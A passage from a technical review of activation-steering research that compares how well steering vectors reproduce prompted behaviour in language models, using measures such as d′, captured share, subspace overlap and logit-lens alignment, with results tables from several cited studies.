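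In the main analysis, the researchers measured overlap using subspaces with the decision-related directions removed, but they deleted the original subspaces, which could still contain those directions. Part of the deletion's effect therefore came from directions that the overlap measure had excluded, which may have made overlap look less predictive than it is.

Deleting a component also differs from adding a steering vector, so the findings apply to steering only to the extent that the model responds similarly to both.

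### Agreement in the log-odds of one concept

If a behavior depends on a single readout, steering and prompting can agree completely on it without agreeing anywhere else. The model by Bigelow and colleagues is of this kind. For a concept such as a psychopathic persona, its formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. The other three numbers describe how strongly the language model responds to steering and to examples. When α is between 0 and 1, each additional example has less effect than the one before.

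The formula gives the number of examples that a given amount of steering can replace. With the made-up values a = 1, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the persona reaches even odds after 36 examples without steering. At steering strengths of 1, 2 and 3, it takes 25, 16 and 9 examples. On real data, the predicted and measured numbers of examples needed to reach even odds had a correlation of 0.97.

The term a·m comes from the assumption that a linear readout of the hidden state gives the log-odds, as in the four-query example. The steering vector then affects the log-odds only through its dot product with the readout, so the researchers didn't need to compare hidden states. The vector's cosine with the prompt's shift can be almost anything.

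The model's correlation with held-out behavior is 0.98, averaged over five personas. This is impressive, but somewhat less so because the formula has four fitted numbers per persona and the probabilities follow smooth curves from near 0 to near 1. The correlation also concerns averages over many questions, so it supports reproduction on average, not query by query. In the four-query example with the readout e₁ + e₂, a model of this kind could match the prompt's average with some steering strength but would miss the difference between queries.

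The model also held only for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Steering had an effect at only one or a few layers, and in Phi-4-mini it had no clear effect in some cases. Bigelow and colleagues tested only two-way concepts and difference-in-means vectors.

They also found that vectors computed from prompts with several examples steered more weakly than vectors from a single query when both were scaled to the same length. They have no explanation for this result, which may seem surprising because adding examples to a prompt strengthens the behavior.

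### Matching the output of an attention head

The theorem by Zhu and Zhu compares prompting and steering by what later tokens receive from them. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and a value vector, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Suppose an existing token has weight a₁ and value v₁, and a prompt token would add weight a₂ and value v₂. Steering the existing token has the same effect as adding the prompt token if it gives the existing token

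weight a₁ + a₂ and value (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

For example, suppose one token has weight 1 and value 0, and a prompt token has weight 3 and value 8. Steering can replace the pair with the first token alone by giving it weight 4 and value 6, which keeps the total weight at 4 and the weighted sum at 24.

A single vector can produce both the right value and the right weight. Values are linear in the hidden states, so moving the existing token's state a fraction a₂/(a₁ + a₂) of the way towards the prompt token's state produces the right value. The weight will usually still be wrong, but adding a multiple of a vector that changes the token's weight and not its value corrects it. The theorem requires such a vector to exist, which is a mild condition. For example, if a head reduces hidden states with 4,096 entries to values with 128, at least 3,968 dimensions of the hidden state have no effect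 on the value.

Adding any vector that affects neither the weight nor the value also preserves the prompt's effect, so two vectors that reproduce that effect exactly can have a cosine near 0.

These results hold for one head at one layer, with the other hidden states fixed. For one prompt token and one steered token, the same vector also works for any other attending token whose query (the vector that determines its attention weights) has the same components along certain directions, of which there are at most two. For queries outside this set, the error is at most proportional to their distance from it. Steering all heads at once requires a single vector that works for every head, which may not exist, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim that steering can match a prompt throughout a model.

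They also compared such a vector with the ordinary difference-in-means vector for safety. They fitted it to match the attention output of all heads at the first generated token, using 100 requests with a safety prompt in OLMo 3 7B. The cosine between the two vectors was positive at every layer they evaluated, but they describe the alignment as partial.

A token-by-token comparison may reveal little about the effect on a head's output, because adding a vector at strength λ to several tokens has nearly the same effect as adding it to just one of them at a higher strength. The required strength is λ times the total attention weight of the steered tokens, divided by the weight of that one token. The match is exact if the vector doesn't change the attention weights. If a head attends equally to 128 tokens, a strength of 0.1 on all of them corresponds to 12.8 on one. The captured share at the other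 127 tokens would then be 0, even if it was high when all 128 were steered. In OLMo 3 7B, the strength predicted by this formula gave the smallest average error of those tested.

In text generation too, across four models and five tasks, steering only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there, often kept much of the control gained by steering every token. After those tokens, no vector moves the hidden states towards the prompted ones, so the effect must reach later tokens through the altered states they attend to or through the text already generated. The experiments don't separate these two routes.

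## Which measures predict that steering reproduces prompted behavior

No published study seems to have computed several of these measures for the same prompt and steering vector and checked which one best predicts that steered outputs match prompted ones. Existing studies each cover one or two measures, and most test whether steering works rather than whether it reproduces the effect of a prompt.

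### What counts as reproducing a prompt

Researchers could use at least four outcomes to compare steered answers with prompted ones:

- The average trait score says how strongly the answers show a behavior. Another language model usually assigns it.
- Per-query agreement is how often steering and the prompt give the same answer to the same query.
- The distance between output distributions, such as the KL divergence, compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
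- Coherence says whether the text still makes sense. Strong steering often ruins it.

A steering method can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the four-query example with the readout e₁ + e₂, the prompt makes a formal answer 63% likely on average, but much likelier for some queries than for others. Suppose a constant vector makes it 63% likely for all four. The average rate then matches, but a prompted answer and a steered answer to the same query agree on formality only 54% of the time, while two prompted answers agree 80% of the time. The average KL divergence is 0.36, whereas it would be 0 if steering reproduced the prompted probabilities for every query.

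Most studies report an average trait score or something similar. Braun, for instance, measures how much steering raises the logit of the answer that shows the behavior relative to that of the other answer. A vector could score well on this measure by producing the behavior more often than a prompt would, or on different queries. None of the studies below reports per-query agreement with prompted answers.

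### Steering models trained to match prompted states

Heyman and Vandeputte come closest to a direct test. They trained steering models on the same prompted answers with two objectives and compared the resulting behavior. One objective minimizes the squared distance between steered and prompted states, summed over the steered layer and all later ones, which is much like maximizing the captured share. The other maximizes the probability of the prompted answer and has no term for the hidden states.

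They applied both objectives to four kinds of steering model, with either a constant strength or a separate strength for each token, at either one layer or all layers. For the persona experiments, a model answered 20 training questions under five instructions, ten times each, and they kept only coherent answers that showed the trait. At test time they adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, which makes the trait scores easier to compare.

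The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over malice, flattery and hallucination. The first number in each cell is for training on likelihood, and the second is for training on states.

| Steering model | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength, one layer | 42.9 / 57.4 | 44.0 / 50.1 | 51.8 / 48.8 |
| Strength per token, one layer | 52.6 / 66.8 | 45.0 / 74.7 | 59.1 / 60.9 |
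| Constant strength, all layers | 85.6 / 95.8 | 85.9 / 91.3 | 73.6 / 83.6 |
| Strength per token, all layers | 94.4 / 92.5 | 82.3 / 96.4 | 65.7 / 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Matching the prompted states gave the higher score in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the average rose from 65 to 75. This suggests that the distance to the prompted states matters for behavior. But matching states also provides more training signal than the likelihood objective. For each token, the states supply thousands of target numbers at every layer, while the likelihood depends on the probability of a single token. With a small training set, the extra signal could improve scores even if closeness to the prompted states did not itself matter.

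The results were very different for formatting instructions, such as answering in lowercase or without commas. A script checked whether the answers complied, and the table gives the percentage that did.

| Steering model | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength, one layer | 11.6 / 12.4 | 10.7 / 10.6 | 19.0 / 8.7 | 13.4 / 12.8 |
| Strength per token, one layer | 62.8 / 29.3 | 54.9 / 39.0 | 62.7 / 22.3 | 66.1 / 47.5 |
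| Constant strength, all layers | 61.9 / 13.4 | 36.9 / 18.4 | 69.2 / 37.0 | 50.4 / 19.0 |
| Strength per token, all layers | 69.0 / 48.8 | 68.7 / 61.2 | 61.1 / 54.1 | 71.9 / 71.3 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

Training on likelihood did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, often by a wide margin. Even when Heyman and Vandeputte left out instructions that take arguments, it still did better in all but one of the comparisons between models with a separate strength for each token. The exception was on Gemma-2-9B. They attribute the result to the poor fit of a single direction, which affects a model less when it is trained only on the output.

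Steering strength may also be part of the explanation. For formatting, the researchers fixed the strength at 1 instead of adjusting it to match coherence. If a single direction fits the prompted states badly, minimizing squared error produces a weak intervention, because a strong one in a poor direction would increase the error. Consistent with this, models trained on states always wrote more coherent text than their counterparts trained on likelihood, except for the constant vectors at one layer, which barely worked. Some of the state-trained models might have followed more instructions at a higher strength.

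Results on AxBench depended on the model. The benchmark tests whether models can bring 500 concepts into their answers. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine ratings for the concept, fluency and relevance to the question.

| Steering model | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant strength, one layer | 0.504 / 0.311 | 0.633 / 0.903 |
| Strength per token, one layer | 0.618 / 0.367 | 0.667 / 0.896 |
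| Constant strength, all layers | 0.792 / 0.783 | 0.757 / 1.053 |
| Strength per token, all layers | 0.690 / 0.871 | 0.827 / 1.120 |
| Prompt | 0.720 | 1.054 |

Matching states did better in all four comparisons on the larger model and in one of four on the smaller one. A more capable model wrote the training answers for this benchmark, so the prompted states were recorded while the model being steered read that model's answers after a prompt. These states may be a worse target than states from answers the model wrote itself.

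The best steering model had a higher combined score than prompting on both versions of Gemma, but this doesn't mean it reproduced the prompted behavior. On Gemma-2-2B, its answers scored 1.06 for the concept and 1.43 for relevance, compared with 0.72 and 1.76 for the prompted answers. The combined score doesn't show that the steered answers expressed the concept more strongly but answered the question less well.

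### When the steered states are far from the prompted ones

The layer at which the distance is measured also matters. In Llama-3.2-3B, a distance measured some layers after the steered layer would have predicted behavior better than one measured at the steered layer. The single-layer methods' relative error for flattery was above 1 at the steered layer, which should have meant failure, and fell below 1 only in later layers. Yet the two single-layer models trained on states reached average trait scores of 79.3 and 91.1 when Heyman and Vandeputte allowed coherence to drop to 80 out of 100. Ten layers after a constant vector was added, the steered shifts had begun to vary from token to token in a pattern like the prompt's.

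The same model provides an apparent counterexample to the idea that closer states mean better steering. Of the methods that steer at every layer, the one with a separate strength for each token came closest to the prompted flattery states. It scored 92.5 for the three traits, while the less faithful constant vectors scored 95.8. (The error curve covers only flattery and the scores average three traits, so the comparison is loose.)

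But the order reverses if the aim is to reproduce the prompt's behavior. The prompt scored 91.5, and the more faithful model missed that score by 1.0, while the constant vectors missed it by 4.3. In Llama-3.1-8B, the misses were 0.7 and 4.4. In Qwen, however, both models trained on states overshot the prompt's score by about 12 points, while constant vectors trained on likelihood missed it by only 2.

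The selection of training answers may explain the overshoot. The steering models learned only from cases where the prompt had worked, and Qwen's prompt worked least well. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that a model trained this way can outperform prompting on average. Even a model that perfectly matched the successful prompted states would therefore have a different success rate from the prompt.

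### Consistency and separation of the training examples

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and Braun's later thesis try to predict steering success from the examples used to build the vector, using 36 multiple-choice datasets and Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

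Datasets whose activation differences had a higher average cosine with the steering vector showed larger steering effects and fewer reversals. So did datasets with a higher discriminability index, d′, which measures how well the two groups of examples separate along the steering vector:

d′ = distance between the two average projections / √(average of the two variances)

A high d′ is possible even when steering misses most of what a prompt does, because d′, unlike the captured share, is unaffected by anything perpendicular to the steering vector. In the four-query example, all prompted states project to 3 on e₁ and all unprompted states project to 0. Both variances are therefore zero and d′ is infinite, although e₁ captures only 36% of the shift.

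Vector length confounds the correlation with effect size. Braun used a multiplier of 1 for every steering vector without rescaling them to a common length. When activation differences agree in direction, less of their length cancels in the average, so the steering vector is longer and shifts activations more. The more steerable datasets also had longer individual differences. The correlation with reversals is better evidence, because lengthening a vector does not change the direction of its effect, at least for small changes.

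Agreement among the differences predicted steering much less well when Braun compared ways of building the vector. Some of his vectors were the mean shift between prompts that told the model to show the behavior and prompts that told it to avoid it. The individual shifts agreed so well that, for most datasets, vectors built from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector. The instruction-based vectors still didn't steer clearly better than vectors from other prompt types. A likely reason is that every pair contained the same two instructions, which cause a large common shift even if not all of it matters for the behavior.

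Across whole datasets, many of the correlations between the effects of different prompt types were above 0.8. Across individual questions, the correlations were much lower, and some were negative. Vectors with low cosines to one another can thus perform similarly on average but act on different questions. Neither study reports whether the cosines predict this disagreement.

### Choosing layers and predicting single answers

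Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested whether d′ can also identify the best layer to steer. They used five behaviors in three models and chose the best of five strengths at each layer, so vector length was less of a problem than in Braun's work. For multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement at the best layer found in a full search of 22 layers. Picking the best of the three layers with the highest d′ raised this to 97%. These percentages don't show how much d′ improves on always steering at a middle layer, which might also do well.

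They then repeated the test on longer answers. They computed one set of vectors from the states just before the model began to answer, using system prompts written to elicit a behavior or its opposite. The layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 80% of the available improvement, and the best of the top three achieved 99%. Individual cases could be much worse. For hallucination in Llama, the top-ranked layer scored 0.44 when 0.97 was possible.

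Individual answers were harder to predict. Hundia and colleagues steered the model, ran its answer through the unsteered model, and checked which side of the midpoint between the two groups of training examples the resulting state fell on. For multiple-choice questions about three of the behaviors, this almost always predicted whether the answer showed the behavior, with correlations of 0.92 to 1.00. For survival instinct and sycophancy, where d′ was low, the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.30. For longer answers, the results varied too much across behaviors and models for the state's position to be a dependable guide.

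A richer set of measurements may predict better. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Fan and colleagues had used the geometry of hidden states early in an answer to predict which combinations of prompt, concept and strength would steer successfully. Again, this predicts whether steering will work, not whether it will give the prompted answer.

### Fifty behaviors without a correlation

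Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relationship between separation and steering success. They built vectors for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, from five prompts that encouraged each behavior and five that discouraged it, with 20 questions per prompt. The separation between the two groups correlated at −0.045 with the average trait score under steering. With 50 behaviors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong correlation is unlikely.

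This contradicts Braun less than it seems to. The paper describes separation in one place as the difference between the groups' activations and in another as the difference between their trait scores. Unlike d′, neither version divides by the variation within each group. A long vector can come from two widely scattered groups that overlap.

The choice of steering strengths could also hide a relationship between vector length and trait scores. Scores first rose and then fell as steering became stronger. A longer vector would reach the peak and start to decline at lower strength settings, so an average over several settings might show no effect of length. Scores under steering also include any trait expression the model would show without it, so the gain over the unsteered model would be a fairer outcome measure.

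The kind of behavior predicted the result much better. Bas and Novak also scored Llama when a prompt asked for each behavior:

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched the prompt on average for traits and misaligned behavior but fell far short for personas and public figures. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency but can't easily supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Even the first two rows overstate the match, because across all behaviors, steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and were also much less relevant to the question.

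### Alignment with the output

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between two predictors. The first is the accuracy of the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token scores to an earlier layer's hidden states. If the correct answer already has the highest score at that layer, the information is in a form that the output can use. The second is the accuracy of a trained linear classifier, which can use any direction in which the answers differ.

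The classifier was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering had no effect in the early layers. Logit-lens accuracy was zero in those layers and rose in the later layers, where steering worked. For example, adding a Paris vector at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at the middle layer did nothing.

Across 24 pairs of concepts in each of five models, the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer correlated with the largest increase in the target word's probability under steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the logit lens never detects and steering never produces. Without them, it fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the other three.

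Depth is another confound, since both quantities rise towards the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlation across layers fell from 0.78 to 0.51 when Billa controlled for layer number, so depth explains only part of the relationship.

Layers where small random changes to the hidden state had the largest effects on the output tended to be the worst ones to steer, with a rank correlation of −0.71. Successful steering depends on whether the vector raises the score of the right token. Steering failed for odd and even numbers, where logit-lens accuracy reached 0.27 but 13,439 other tokens ranked above "odd" when the steering vector itself was multiplied by the output matrix.

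This agrees with the evidence from Sharma and colleagues, whose overlap measure lost predictive power in one model when they removed directions related to the decision. However, Billa's method needs a behavior that a single token can express, so it suits naming capital cities better than flattery. It also doesn't compare steering with a prompt.

### Removing a prompt's direction from a steering vector

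A correlation can't show whether a steering vector works because it agrees with a prompt's shift. *Where Steering Signals Come From* reports an experiment that gives more direct evidence. The researchers built one steering vector from texts that contained answers with the target behavior. They built a second direction, u, from prompts that asked for the behavior, demonstrated it or both, using the model's states just before the behavior would appear. They then subtracted the first vector's projection onto u and steered again with the remainder.

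| Text used for the vector | Model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | Gemma-2-9B | 52.1% | 30.5% |
| Prompt and answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.1% | 14.9% |
| Prompt and answer | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7% | 33.4% |
| Answer only | Gemma-2-9B | 28.1% | 20.8% |
| Answer only | Llama-3.1-8B | 11.9% | 8.7% |
| Answer only | Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% | 12.3% |

Removing one direction eliminated 26% to 41% of the original success rate. This is good evidence that these vectors work partly by moving the states along a direction in which prompts also move them. The rest of each vector kept most of the original effect, so a low cosine with u does not imply that steering will fail.

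The experiment would be more convincing with a control that removes another direction of similar importance. The experiment may also understate the prompt's contribution, because u is the first principal component of centered differences, which can leave out the mean shift, as e₂ does in the four-query example.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues built steering vectors for traits such as malice and flattery. The projection of a prompt's last hidden state onto such a vector correlated with how strongly the answer showed the trait. Like the hidden-state similarity that Kwon and colleagues used, this projection is useful for spotting prompts that will bring out a trait.

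The projection of a prompt's activation shift onto a steering vector predicts what the prompt will do, but not what steering will do. Suppose each of several prompts raises the first and fourth entries of a hidden state equally, and only the fourth affects the trait. The projection onto e₁, the unit vector for the first entry, would predict the trait perfectly across the prompts, but steering with e₁ would have no effect. Ruling this out for any particular vector requires steering experiments.

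### How the measures rank

The table orders the measures by the strength of the evidence that they predict anything about steering.

| Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the output | rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering success over 24 concept pairs | single-token answers only |
| Separation along the steering vector (d′) | predicts success over 36 datasets and finds good layers in three models | unreliable for single answers |
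| Distance to the prompted states, or captured share | training on it won 10 of 12 persona comparisons | won only 1 of 16 formatting comparisons |
| Cosine of each difference with the steering vector | predicts success over 36 datasets | doesn't identify the best type of training prompt |
| Cosine between steering vector and prompt-induced shift | removing a shared direction weakens steering | vectors with low cosines to one another can work equally well |
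| Subspace overlap | weak correlations with side effects between behaviors | tests removed directions instead of adding vectors |
| CKA | correlates with how much prompts vary a model's answers | doesn't change when steering adds the same vector to every state |

Distance to the prompted states is probably the first measure to use for the narrower question of whether steering reproduces a prompt. It is the only measure in the table that researchers have varied through training and then compared with the prompt's own score. The evidence supports it for persona traits, on average, and mostly when steering acts at every layer. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's fitted maps also support it, since the more flexible maps also came closer to the reference answers.

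The ranking of these measures is uncertain because steering strength affects nearly every outcome, and only some experiments adjusted it separately for each method. A measure that depends on vector length may appear to predict success because longer vectors shift activations more.

Many quantities rise with layer depth, including the length of a prompt's shift and the accuracy of the logit lens, so a correlation pooled over layers may reflect depth alone. Measuring the distance only at the steered layer can hide a correlation, because a successful vector can look worse there than no steering.

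The last confound is the origin of the steering vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte trained theirs on the states that the prompt produced, and some of the vectors in the other studies came from contrasting prompts. This shared origin could explain both why the vectors match a prompt's shift and why they steer successfully, even if a closer match did nothing to improve steering. Vectors from unrelated data would avoid this problem, but there is hardly any published evidence on them.
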